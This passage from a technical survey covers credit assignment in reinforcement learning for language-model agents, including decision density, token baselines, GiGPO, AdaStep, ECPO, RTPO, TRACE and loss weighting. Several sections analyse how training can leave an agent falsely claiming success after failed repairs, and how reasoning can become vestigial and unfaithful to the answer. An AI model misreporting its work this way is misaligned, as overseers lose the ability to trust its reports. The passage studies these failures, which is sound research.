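| 38 routine turns | 0 | 2.375 | 0 |
| Total variance | | 2.43 | 0.058 |

Both methods have the same signal, but the perfect critic's signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{2.43/0.058} \approx 6.5$ times that of episode-level credit. Averaging over $N$ episodes raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so episode-level credit would need about 42 times as many episodes for an equally clean update. Almost all of the extra noise comes from the routine turns. If the agent took 158 routine turns instead of 38, the decision density would fall to a quarter and the 6.5-fold gap would double to about 13.

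Pernot and Retault prove this relationship in general. If $\rho$ is the decision density, then

$$\frac{\text{signal-to-noise ratio, turn-level}}{\text{signal-to-noise ratio, episode-level}} \;\propto\; \rho^{-1/2}.$$

The estimate holds the number of critical turns fixed and adds routine ones. The signal doesn't change, because the expected update from a routine turn is zero. With a perfect critic, routine turns also have zero advantage, so the noise doesn't change either. With episode-level credit, each routine turn adds its own noise to the update, so the variance grows in proportion to episode length and the standard deviation in proportion to the square root of that length.

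Besides the perfect critic, the proof assumes that the signal and noise from the critical turns stay within fixed bounds as the episode gets longer, and that the number of routine turns grows in proportion to the episode's length. The multiplier must not vanish on episodes with many routine turns, as it does when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. The scores at routine turns must add up roughly like independent noise rather than all point the same way.

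The assumption most likely to fail is that the policy varies its behaviour at routine turns. Training often makes a policy more deterministic, and an action the agent nearly always takes has a score close to zero. If the agent in our example chose the same option 99% of the time at each routine turn, the 38 turns would add only 0.09 to the variance, and the critic's advantage would shrink from 6.5 to 1.6. Pernot and Retault therefore treat the law as an upper limit on what better credit assignment can gain in real tasks.

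For an imperfect critic, they replace $\rho^{-1/2}$ with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise per turn that the critic's errors add to the gradient. When $\sigma^2$ is much smaller than the density, little changes. When it is three times the density, half the advantage is gone. Beyond that, the gain levels off however rare the critical turns are, since the critic now puts noise of its own on every routine turn. This version assumes that the critic's errors average out. A critic with systematic errors could push the policy in the wrong direction, and no number of extra episodes would fix that.

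Pernot and Retault conclude that decision density, rather than episode length, determines how noisy episode-level credit is. This is right for episodes that get longer by adding routine turns, but their proof doesn't cover episodes that get longer by adding critical ones. In those episodes, each decision's credit includes noise from all the other decisions, even if the density is 1.

### The Diluted Doors experiments

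To test the law, Pernot and Retault built a small game, *Diluted Doors*, in which they could set the decision density exactly. Each episode has four critical turns. At each critical turn, the agent picks one of four doors, only one of which is right, and the right doors stay the same across episodes. Each choice of door is followed by $L$ routine turns, where the agent picks one of four paths that all lead to equivalent situations. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a reward equal to the fraction of doors it chose correctly. The decision density is $1/(1+L)$, so raising $L$ from 0 to 50 lowers the density from 1 to $1/51$ and lengthens the episode from 4 turns to 204. The policy is a transformer with about 30,000 parameters.

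The first experiment measured gradients before any training, when the policy chooses almost at random and a formula gives the exact value of every situation. The turn-level signal-to-noise ratio was 2.30 times the episode-level one at a density of 1, and 17.41 times at a density of $1/51$. That is a 7.6-fold increase, compared with the law's prediction of $\sqrt{51} \approx 7.1$. The fitted exponent across all densities was $-0.508$. The turn-level ratio was 2.30 times higher even without routine turns because the results of other doors also add noise to each door's credit.

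In the second experiment, they trained the policy and counted the steps until its average reward reached 0.9. At a density of 1, both methods took about 77 steps. At a density of $1/51$, episode-level credit took 225 steps and turn-level credit took 102. Across paired runs, episode-level credit took 2.1 times as many steps on average, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.5.

So a signal-to-noise ratio 17 times as high only halved the number of training steps. The two numbers needn't match, since a policy can improve with fairly noisy gradients, and the first experiment looked only at the start of training. The critic was also less accurate in the second experiment. It estimated the value of each situation from eight fresh continuations, which at the lowest density means over 1,600 partial episodes for each complete one. The count of training steps leaves out this extra sampling. A learned critic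 would need a different amount of computation and make different errors.

Pernot and Retault did not test real language-model agents. The closest evidence from such agents is in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), which argues that under uniform credit, reasoning tokens dominate the update even though a few action decisions mostly determine the outcome. In GRPO runs on Sokoban, Sudoku and WebShop, models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters often reached a good policy and then got much worse. Giving tokens within an episode different weights either prevented the decline or helped the model recover. This fits the dilution account, but reasoning tokens differ from routine turns, and a paragraph of reasoning may well determine the action that follows it.

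### Noise from the score vectors

Some tokens add far more noise than others. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an episode's score vectors add up like a random walk. Each one averages zero given everything before it, so the expected squared length of the sum equals the sum of the expected squared lengths. If all tokens had scores of the same size, a final report of 300 tokens would contribute 1.7% of the noise variance in an episode of 17,800 tokens. But tokens that the model was unlikely to write add much more noise than tokens it was nearly certain to write, which add almost none.

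They call the running total of squared score lengths the *realised energy*:

$$W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \|u_j\|^2 .$$

This total matters because the average reward is not the baseline that minimises noise. For example, the fix at turn 15 works 80% of the time after a correct diagnosis, so a perfect critic subtracts 0.8. A working fix contributes $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ to the update, and a failed one contributes $(-0.8) \times (-0.8) = 0.64$. Both push towards working fixes, but the size of the push depends heavily on whether the batch includes a rare failure.

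The classical solution weights each reward by its squared score when computing the baseline. Failures have a score four times as large, so they count 16 times as much, which lowers the baseline from 0.8 to 0.2. A working fix now contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and a failed one contributes $(-0.2) \times (-0.8) = 0.16$. The average update is the same as before, but the noise is gone because both outcomes contribute the same amount.

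The Optimal Token Baseline extends this idea to whole sequences by weighting each attempt's reward by its energy so far. With a single reward at the end, the baseline at token $t$ is

$$\hat{B}_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i \, W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}},$$

where the sum covers the attempts in the group that are still running at that token. If a successful attempt has an energy of 100 at some point and a failed one has 300, the baseline is 0.25. The successful attempt's token gets a multiplier of $+0.75$ and the noisier one's gets only $-0.25$.

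Computing the true score of every token would require a separate backward pass through the model for each. Li, Xu and colleagues instead estimate its squared length from the probabilities that the model has already produced:

$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_{v} \pi(v)^2 ,$$

where $y_t$ is the token the model wrote and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, $\hat{w}_t$ is 0.5. If it gives one token 99% and another 1%, $\hat{w}_t$ is 0.0002 for the likely token and 1.96 for the unlikely one. This quantity is the squared gradient at the model's output. It is proportional to the squared gradient of the last layer, because modern models normalise the input to that layer to a nearly constant length. That the same holds for the rest of the network is an assumption.

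The baseline is optimal only under further approximations, including that the score vectors within a sequence tend to point in similar directions and that attempts at the same task have similar energy still to come. The first can't be true of every pair of positions, because the average inner product between the scores at two different positions is zero, for the same reason that the scores form a random walk. So the experiments are better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

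Those experiments trained models on mathematics problems, both without tools and with up to five turns of running Python code. With Python, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new baseline reached a best score of 28.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 18.5% with GRPO. Most of the competing methods collapsed within about 100 steps in this setting as the gradient suddenly grew, while training with the new baseline stayed stable. Groups of 4 attempts performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens without tools and 68% fewer with them.

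Length was a poor guide to noise. Within a group, longer attempts tended to have less energy, and using length in place of energy led to early collapse. This supports Pernot and Retault's view that length alone doesn't determine how much episode-level credit hurts training. But even the longest test allowed only ten turns, far fewer than a coding agent takes.

The new baseline is a weighted average of rewards, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it always lies between 0 and 1. Every token of a successful attempt therefore still gets a positive or zero multiplier, and every token of a failed attempt gets a negative or zero one. The baseline reduces the noise in these updates, but it can't distinguish an accurate final report from a false one.

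### What happens to turns without a signal

At a turn without a signal, the random pushes add up to a drift whose speed depends on how strongly the policy already prefers one action. For the agent that claims success after 60% of its failed repairs, the push on the log-odds after each failure averages zero but has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. With a step size of 0.01, the log-odds typically move by about 0.5 after 10,000 failures. Noise alone might therefore change the rate at which the agent claims success after a failed repair from 60% to 48% or 71%.

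If an agent starts out claiming success 99% of the time, that rate hardly changes. The variance per failure is now $0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.01$, so after the same 10,000 failures the rate would typically still be between 98.9% and 99.1%. In this simple model, which ignores side effects from training on other turns, strong habits drift less than weak ones.

The reasoning that models write before an answer provides some evidence that old habits persist. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token and compared the probability of the model's answer with its probability given the full reasoning. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively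 fixed before it began to reason.

The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the reasoning ended up neither influencing the answer nor letting another model work it out, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. Tasks with higher starting scores tended to have higher final scores (rank correlation 0.40). The correlation was 0.62 for a second measure, whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

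We would expect these correlations if training leaves unrewarded habits alone, but they may also arise because some puzzles need written reasoning both before and after training. Random drift can't explain all of the results either, because the importance of the reasoning tended to fall substantially on tasks where accuracy improved by less than 50 percentage points, presumably because the model was learning to answer without it. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that mattered and that others could follow, both measures rose and accuracy held up.

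The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests why reasoning can persist, like a vestigial organ, without contributing to the answer. Early in training, some line of reasoning correlates with right answers, so the reward reinforces it. Later, the model learns to produce the right answer directly. The reasoning then no longer affects the reward, so training doesn't remove it. The author warns that parts of this account may be significantly wrong.

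According to the post, training reinforces text that correlates with success, whether or not the text causes it. That can't be quite right for the expected update. In a given situation, text that has no effect on what follows can accompany success by chance in one batch, but over many batches training doesn't consistently make it more or less likely, just as with any routine action. The post's account better fits a step that was critical early in training and became routine later.

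The experiment behind the post used a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Andy Arditi forced it to give its recommendation without reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

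The post concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would get half the cases right, the model lost between about a third and a half of its advantage over guessing, so the reasoning may still have contributed to its accuracy. A second pattern in the loan study gives the post's conclusion some support. After training, the model tended to mention an attribute more if mentioning it had gone along with correct answers before training, and less if it had gone along with wrong ones. One commenter objected that a length penalty would probably remove useless reasoning, and the author agreed. With such a penalty, unnecessary tokens lower the reward instead of leaving it unchanged.

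If the account is right, it applies to some late behaviours of agents better than to others. An agent might learn to rerun the tests after every fix while its fixes are unreliable, and keep doing so once they nearly always work. But a final report that no grader has ever read was never critical, so its form would have to come from what the model learned before reinforcement learning, from drift, or from side effects of training on other turns. This is still conjecture, because the loan model and the puzzle-solving models each gave a single answer and had no late turns to test it on.

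## Choosing a way to give each turn its own credit

To credit a turn accurately, we need to know how the episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently at that point. GRPO doesn't provide this information because it only compares whole episodes. Other methods compare attempts that happened to pass through the same state, start new attempts from a saved state, or use a model to score the progress so far. Zhang's survey covers 56 credit-assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, 31 of them for agents.

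### Attempts that pass through the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), a 2025 extension of GRPO, looks for states that recur among the attempts at one task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, describe the steps:

1. Run a group of attempts at the same task and compute each attempt's episode-level advantage $A_E$, as in GRPO.
2. Find every state that occurs more than once in the group. Each of these is an *anchor state*.
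3. For each visit to an anchor state, compute the discounted return $R_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$. Here $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 (0.95 in their experiments).
4. Compare that return with the returns from the other visits to the same state. This gives a local advantage $A_S$.
5. Add the two advantages, usually with $\omega = 1$:

$$A = A_E + \omega A_S, \qquad A_S = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(\text{returns from this state})}{\mathrm{std}(\text{returns from this state})} .$$

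In the 40-turn repair, the chance of success after a wrong diagnosis is 0.2. If several attempts reach the same state after that mistake, the local term compares a fix with an average of about 0.2, whereas GRPO compares it with 0.5. The local term therefore excludes noise from the diagnosis but still includes noise from later turns, since each visit provides only one return.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the original GiGPO results for Qwen2.5 models. On ALFWorld, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 77.6% to 90.8% with 7 billion. On WebShop, it raised the rate from 56.8% to 67.4% with the smaller model and from 66.1% to 75.2% with the larger one. But when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld, GRPO and GiGPO both reached 71.1%.

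### How far to trust a local comparison

A comparison based on a few attempts can mislead. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a pot and put it on a stove. In four attempts it washed the pot at the same sink, which doesn't cool it. One of those attempts later succeeded, and GiGPO gave the washing an advantage of $+4.13$ in that attempt and $-0.74$ in the other three.

AdaStep multiplies the local term by a coefficient for each anchor state. Wang and colleagues choose the coefficient that brings the scaled local advantage as close as possible, in mean squared error, to the true one:

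$$w^*(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)]} .$$

The numerator is the variance that comes from this action, and the extra term in the denominator is the variance still to come. The coefficient is near 1 if the action mostly decides the return and near 0 if later events do. Since nobody knows the true $Q$, the trainer estimates the coefficient from the returns it already has:

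$$\hat{w}(s) = 1 - \frac{\sum_a (n_a/N)\, v_a}{v} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits to the state, $n_a$ is the number of those visits in which the agent took action $a$, $v$ is the variance of all the returns, and $v_a$ is the variance of the returns that followed action $a$.

Suppose ten attempts at the repair reach turn 5 in the same state. Five make the right diagnosis and four of those succeed. The other five make the wrong one and one of them succeeds. Ignoring discounting, the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ overall and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ within each diagnosis, so

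$$\hat{w} = 1 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.16}{0.25} = 0.36 .$$

All ten attempts pass through this state, so the episode-level and local advantages are both $+1$ after a success and $-1$ after a failure. GiGPO's total is $+2$ or $-2$, and AdaStep's is $+1.36$ or $-1.36$. Under AdaStep, a correct diagnosis followed by a bad fix still gets $-1.36$, because the method reduces the weight of the local term but doesn't pool the attempts that took the same action.

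ECPO does pool them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, give every attempt that took the same action in a state the same local advantage, based on that action's average return $\bar{G}_a$. They first shrink this average towards the average $\mu$ for the state:

$$\tilde{\mu}_a = \frac{n_a \bar{G}_a + \kappa \mu}{n_a + \kappa} ,$$

where a larger $\kappa$ shrinks more. They then subtract $\mu$, divide by the spread between actions, and multiply by a gate. The gate is the share of the variance that lies between actions, reduced further when the state has few visits. In the repair, if we ignore the reduction for few visits, a right diagnosis gets a local advantage of $+0.36$ whether or not the fix works. Its total is $+1.36$ after a success and $-0.64$ after a failure.

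ECPO is designed for cases where an action looks better on the evidence of very few attempts. For example, seven of eight attempts might choose action A, with six of them succeeding, while the eighth chooses action B and also succeeds. With $\kappa = 1$, shrinkage halves B's lead over the average, from 0.125 to 0.0625. Dividing by the spread between actions nearly undoes this, because shrinkage reduces the spread too, so B's local advantage only falls from 1.40 to 1.37. The gate has a much larger effect. Because the choice of action accounts for just 2% of the variance, the gate reduces B's local advantage to below 0.03.

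AdaStep, by contrast, estimates a coefficient only if every action in the group has at least two returns. Otherwise it sets the coefficient to 1, so B keeps all of its GiGPO credit. When Wang and colleagues changed this default to 0 with Qwen2.5-7B, success fell from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop and from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld. Comparisons with too few returns to estimate a coefficient therefore seem to help on average in these environments.

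| Method | Model | Environment | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStep | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| AdaStep | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| AdaStep | Qwen3-1.7B | ScienceWorld | 20.6% | 29.9% |
| ECPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ECPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 72.4% | 74.7% |

ECPO's gains over GiGPO were larger with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. The final scores of ECPO and AdaStep aren't directly comparable, because their GiGPO baselines differ. More direct evidence also suggests that AdaStep's credit is more accurate than GiGPO's. On 3,666 groups of visits from WebShop, the mean squared error of its local credit was about a third lower, measured against action averages from held-out attempts.

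Local credit doesn't seem to work well alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with different mixtures of episode-level and local credit. Episode-level credit alone reached 85.9%, local credit alone 84.6%, and an equal mixture 93.1%. Giving local credit more weight on turns where the model's output was more surprising reached 96.9%, though this figure comes from one trained model, at the checkpoint with the best validation score.

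### New attempts from a saved state

If a state doesn't recur by chance, the trainer can recreate it. In RTPO, Li and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The agent makes one complete attempt, called the trunk. The trainer saves the environment at the start of every turn.
2. The trainer restores the environment to the start of the last turn. From there, the current model makes several new attempts, called *siblings*, and runs each to the end.
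3. Each sibling's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the $m$ siblings from that turn:

$$A_{j,k} = R_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i .$$

4. The trainer applies this advantage only to the tokens that the sibling wrote in turn $k$. After the update, it moves back one turn and repeats the process with the updated model.

Comparing siblings removes the noise they inherit from earlier turns, but not the noise from later turns. If training works backwards through the episode, the model has already trained on those later turns by the time it continues from an earlier one. The trunk supplies the starting points but contributes no gradient.

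RTPO used two siblings per turn. Half the time, two siblings at the diagnosis turn in the repair would get the same reward and so produce no update.

With Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.7% on eight mathematics and search benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for GRPO and 57.7% for SeeUPO, another method that updates the last turn first. Better credit may explain only part of RTPO's lead, because RTPO also trains on the same shortened history that the agent saw when it acted. In a separate comparison on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, all methods used the full history, and RTPO led the best of three other methods by only 1.0 point (79.1% against 78.2%, with the lead calculated before rounding). Episodes had at most three turns in mathematics and six in search.

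To compare two actions, the trainer has to return the environment to exactly the same state before each one. Zhang proves that if the trainer does this and treats both continuations alike, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two actions. Feeding the old transcript back to the model isn't enough. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical logs, although the action helps in one and harms in the other. For a coding agent, the transcript alone would not restore the temporary files and running processes that a cleanup turn deals with.

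### Scoring progress and reasoning from hindsight

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, need neither repeated states nor extra attempts. They train search agents on questions with short, known answers. After every tool result, a frozen copy of the initial model calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer, given the transcript so far. Let $\bar{\ell}_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in training, and the next call earns

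$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}} .$$

A turn that halves the gap earns 0.69, however large the gap was. In one search for the venue of a boxing match, opening the match report earned $+5.86$, and a later turn that searched within a page for confirmation earned $+0.00$. Scoring turns this way avoids rewarding padding, but it gives no credit for checking an answer before reporting it.

The trainer averages each call's score with those of the next two calls and adds 0.2 times the result to GRPO's advantage. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3-4B reached 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO.

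GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, at 27.7% and 33.0%. Its local term vanishes when there are no matching states, which would explain why it did no better than GRPO but not why it did worse. Misleading matches or chance variation between training runs may have caused the gap.

TRACE adds a second reward as well as dividing up the outcome reward. The one-step scores in an episode add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so a failed search that left the answer easier to infer earns more than one that found nothing. This second reward depends on having a short correct answer to score. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work for a patch spanning several files or for open-ended work.

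Hindsight methods, which include GraphHCA by Zhu and colleagues, start from the outcome and ask whether an action was more common in successful attempts than the policy alone would lead us to expect. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule turns that comparison into an advantage:

$$A(s,a) = V(s)\left[\frac{P(a \mid s, R=1)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right] .$$

In the repair, the policy makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time, but 80% of successful attempts contain it. The advantage is $0.5 \times (0.8/0.5 - 1) = +0.3$, which matches the direct calculation. However, $P(a \mid s, R=1)$ is hard to estimate. It takes either many visits to the same state or a model to predict it, and any errors in the estimate become errors in the credit.

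### Credit for the last turns

ALFWorld describes a small household in standard phrases, so different attempts often reach identical states. Coding attempts diverge, and by turn 38 of the repair each has read different files and edited the code differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that situations rarely recur word for word in open-ended environments. When a state occurs only once, GiGPO's local term is zero and the turn gets only its episode-level credit. ECPO does the same when a state has fewer than two distinct actions. Both methods therefore probably treat the cleanup and the final report much as GRPO does.

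Matching on the latest observation alone would find more pairs, but it can group turns with different histories. For example, two agents may both have just seen a message that 12 tests passed, although one ran the whole test suite and the other ran only the tests it had written. If both then report "All tests pass", the first report is accurate but the second may be an overclaim. Matching on that message would treat the two reports as the same action in the same situation.

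Even a perfect match wouldn't remove the noise from an ungraded report. After a failed repair, the return is 0 whatever the model reports, so the local term is 0. GiGPO adds that term to an episode-level advantage of $-1$, so the report's total advantage is still $-1$. AdaStep's coefficient and ECPO's gate don't change this, because they can only reduce the local term. The gains in Pernot and Retault's scaling law assume that turn-level credit *replaces* episode-level credit.

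| Method | What it needs | Multiplier on an ungraded report after a failed repair |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Several attempts at the task | −1 |
| GiGPO, AdaStep, ECPO | States that recur across attempts | −1 |
| RTPO | An environment that the trainer can save and restore | 0 |
| Hindsight | The probability of each action given the outcome | 0, if the estimate is accurate |

TRACE isn't in the table because it needs a short answer to score, and a repair doesn't have one. In TRACE's search tasks, the final answer's tokens get only outcome credit, with a weight of 0.05.

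Discounting can make GiGPO discourage cleanup. Suppose eight attempts reach the same state after a working fix and all earn the same reward from the hidden tests. Four write their report immediately and get a return of 1. The other four spend two turns cleaning up first, so their return is discounted to $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the local advantages would be only about $+0.05$ and $-0.05$. The division makes them $+1$ and $-1$. AdaStep wouldn't reduce these advantages, because the action explains all of the variance, which makes the coefficient 1.

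Discounting has a similar effect in WebShop. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent correctly selected the same product option in two successful attempts. GiGPO gave that choice a credit of $+3.33$ in the attempt that took 8 steps and $-1.51$ in the one that took 23. AdaStep gave it $+1.07$ and $+0.35$.

Branching works better near the end of an episode because little remains to generate. In a 40-turn episode, branching two siblings from each of the first three turns requires 234 new turns, while branching two from each of the last three requires only 12. If a final report has 300 tokens, eight alternative reports take 2,400 tokens, or about 13% of what Liufu and colleagues' agent writes in one full attempt. The model also has to process the long transcript first, but it can do this once for all eight reports.

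But if no grader reads the report, all eight alternatives get the same reward and an advantage of zero. This would remove the random drift that GRPO causes. An agent that claims success after 60% of its failed repairs would keep doing so at about that rate, apart from side effects of training on other turns. It wouldn't become more honest, because assigning credit only divides the reward among turns, and this reward doesn't depend on whether the report is true.

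Finer credit becomes useful once the reward depends on the report. Under the earlier reward of 0.2 for admitting a failure and 0 for a false claim, if one of two siblings admits the failure and the other makes a false claim, the first gets $+0.1$ and the second gets $-0.1$, regardless of how the other attempts at the task turned out.

The benchmark results provide little evidence about ungraded endings. ALFWorld episodes last at most 50 steps, and the agent chooses each action from a list. WebShop episodes last at most 15 or 30 steps and end with a purchase, which the environment scores. The search and mathematics tasks used for RTPO and TRACE end with a short answer that the grader checks. In all of these tests the reward depends directly on how the episode ends, and none of them requires the agent to clean up or write a report on its work.

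## Checking how the training code weights early and late tokens

A credit-assignment method gives each token a multiplier, but the training code can change that multiplier before updating the model. The code averages over tokens, and it may discount rewards over time, drop some episodes, stop others early, or ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much. Each of these choices can give the end of an episode more or less weight than the beginning.

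More weight isn't always better. If no grader reads the final report, its expected update is zero, and extra weight only makes it drift faster. Some weighting choices make the multiplier depend on what the agent wrote as well as on the reward. The updates to an ungraded report then no longer average to zero, and training pushes it in a consistent, unintended direction.

### Averaging the loss

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each episode and then over episodes. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages the loss over all tokens in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate.

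Suppose one episode has 10,000 trained tokens and another has 100,000, and each ends with a 300-token report.

| Averaging | Report in the short episode | Report in the long episode |
|---|---|---|
| Per episode, then over episodes | 1.5% of the total weight | 0.15% |
| Over all tokens, or with a constant divisor | 0.27% | 0.27% |

Within the long episode, the report has 0.3% of the weight whether the code divides the loss by a constant or by the episode's length. This small share doesn't leave a graded report undertrained, because its tokens' gradients point in a consistent direction. With a constant divisor, 90,000 extra tokens of earlier work add noise but don't change the report's contribution to the gradient. Per-episode averaging makes that contribution ten times smaller.

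Dividing by episode length also makes the multiplier depend on how much the agent writes, so the pushes on an ungraded report no longer cancel. Let the agent choose a long report with probability $p$ and a short one otherwise, and let $\hat{A}$ be the episode's advantage. If $L_{\text{long}}$ and $L_{\text{short}}$ are the resulting episode lengths, the expected push on the log-odds of the long report is

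$$g = p(1-p)\,\hat{A}\left(\frac{1}{L_{\text{long}}} - \frac{1}{L_{\text{short}}}\right).$$

The bracket is negative, so the push favours short reports after a success and long ones after a failure.

For example, suppose an agent writes 17,500 tokens and then a report of either 300 or 1,200 tokens, with equal probability. Multiplying by the average length of 18,250 makes the numbers comparable with the earlier ones. After a failed repair, the short report gets a multiplier of $-1.025$ and the long one gets $-0.976$, so the push towards the long report is $0.25 \times 0.049 \approx 0.012$. This is about 4% of the push on the diagnosis at turn 5, which is 0.30 because its average multipliers are $+0.6$ and $-0.6$. Cleanup also adds tokens, so the same bias discourages it after a success and encourages it after a failure.

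These opposite pushes produce different habits only if the agent can tell success from failure, for instance by running good tests. Otherwise they largely offset each other. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because positive and negative samples are roughly balanced within each step.

The bias is much stronger if the code treats each turn as a separate sample. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of training methods for agents, splits episodes this way. If the code then averages over the tokens of each turn, every turn gets the same total weight. A 60-token report in a 60-turn episode gets 1.7% of the weight instead of 0.3%, but the weight on each of its tokens now depends only on the report's length. With an average turn of 300 tokens, the two reports in the example would get $-1$ and $-0.25$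 after a failure. The push towards the long report rises to 0.19, more than half as strong as the push on the diagnosis. Most of the methods in *ARLArena* avoid this by averaging over all tokens.

Experiments on mathematics problems support the predicted direction. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that its answers kept getting longer even after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

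Other results are weaker. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO while right answers stayed at about 212, but the test covered only 100 school mathematics questions, so the difference could be chance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong answers, and found the same trends in performance with and without the length bias. All four papers studied single answers, whose whole length can vary, whereas in a long agent episode the length of the report changes the total by only a few per cent.

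You can't tell from an algorithm's name which average the code uses. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, including the widely used libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl. All five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

### Discounts and traces

Besides the discount factor $\gamma$, PPO's generalised advantage estimation (GAE) uses a second decay factor, $\lambda$:

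$$\hat{A}_k = \sum_{j \ge k} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-k}\, \delta_j ,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change in the critic's prediction at token $j$. At the last token, $\delta$ is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, this final surprise has a weight of only 0.6% at a token 100 positions earlier.

| Setting | Last token of a 300-token report | First token of the report | Fix (turn 15 of 40) | Diagnosis (turn 5 of 40) |
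|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discount of 0.95 per turn | 100% | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ per turn | 100% | 100% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ per token | 100% | below 0.0001% | about 0 | about 0 |

In the two rows with $\lambda$, early turns can still get credit from the critic. If the critic's prediction jumps when the agent finds the right component, the diagnosis gets full credit for that jump. When $\lambda$ is small, early credit depends on the critic, while credit for the last few tokens always uses the actual reward. Token-level traces therefore favour the end of the episode when the critic is poor.

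A poor critic can also train the agent to overclaim, even if no grader reads the report. Suppose a repair has failed but the critic predicts a reward of 0.4, because it can't distinguish working fixes from failed ones. Claims of success usually accompany real successes, so a claim raises the prediction to 0.5 and an admission of failure lowers it to 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, the change in the prediction and its later correction cancel, and both reports get an advantage of $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$. But the correction comes about 300 tokens later, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ per token it has almost no weight, and the claim gets an advantage of about $+0.10$ while the admission gets about $-0.15$.

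If the agent claims success 60% of the time, the expected push towards claiming it is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.06$. This is larger than the 0.048 push towards honesty from rewarding an admission with 0.2. The critic's predictions in this example are invented, and the effect would be smaller if the critic corrected itself within a few tokens.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that critic errors in the middle of a turn can reverse an update. In the paper's example, the first of four tokens decides whether the reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The critic's prediction is correct at the start of the turn, but midway through, it predicts 0.35 for the better option and 0.65 for the worse one. With $\lambda = 0.8$ per token, the better option gets an advantage of $-0.048$. An estimate that uses only predictions at turn boundaries gives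 the correct advantage of $+0.05$.

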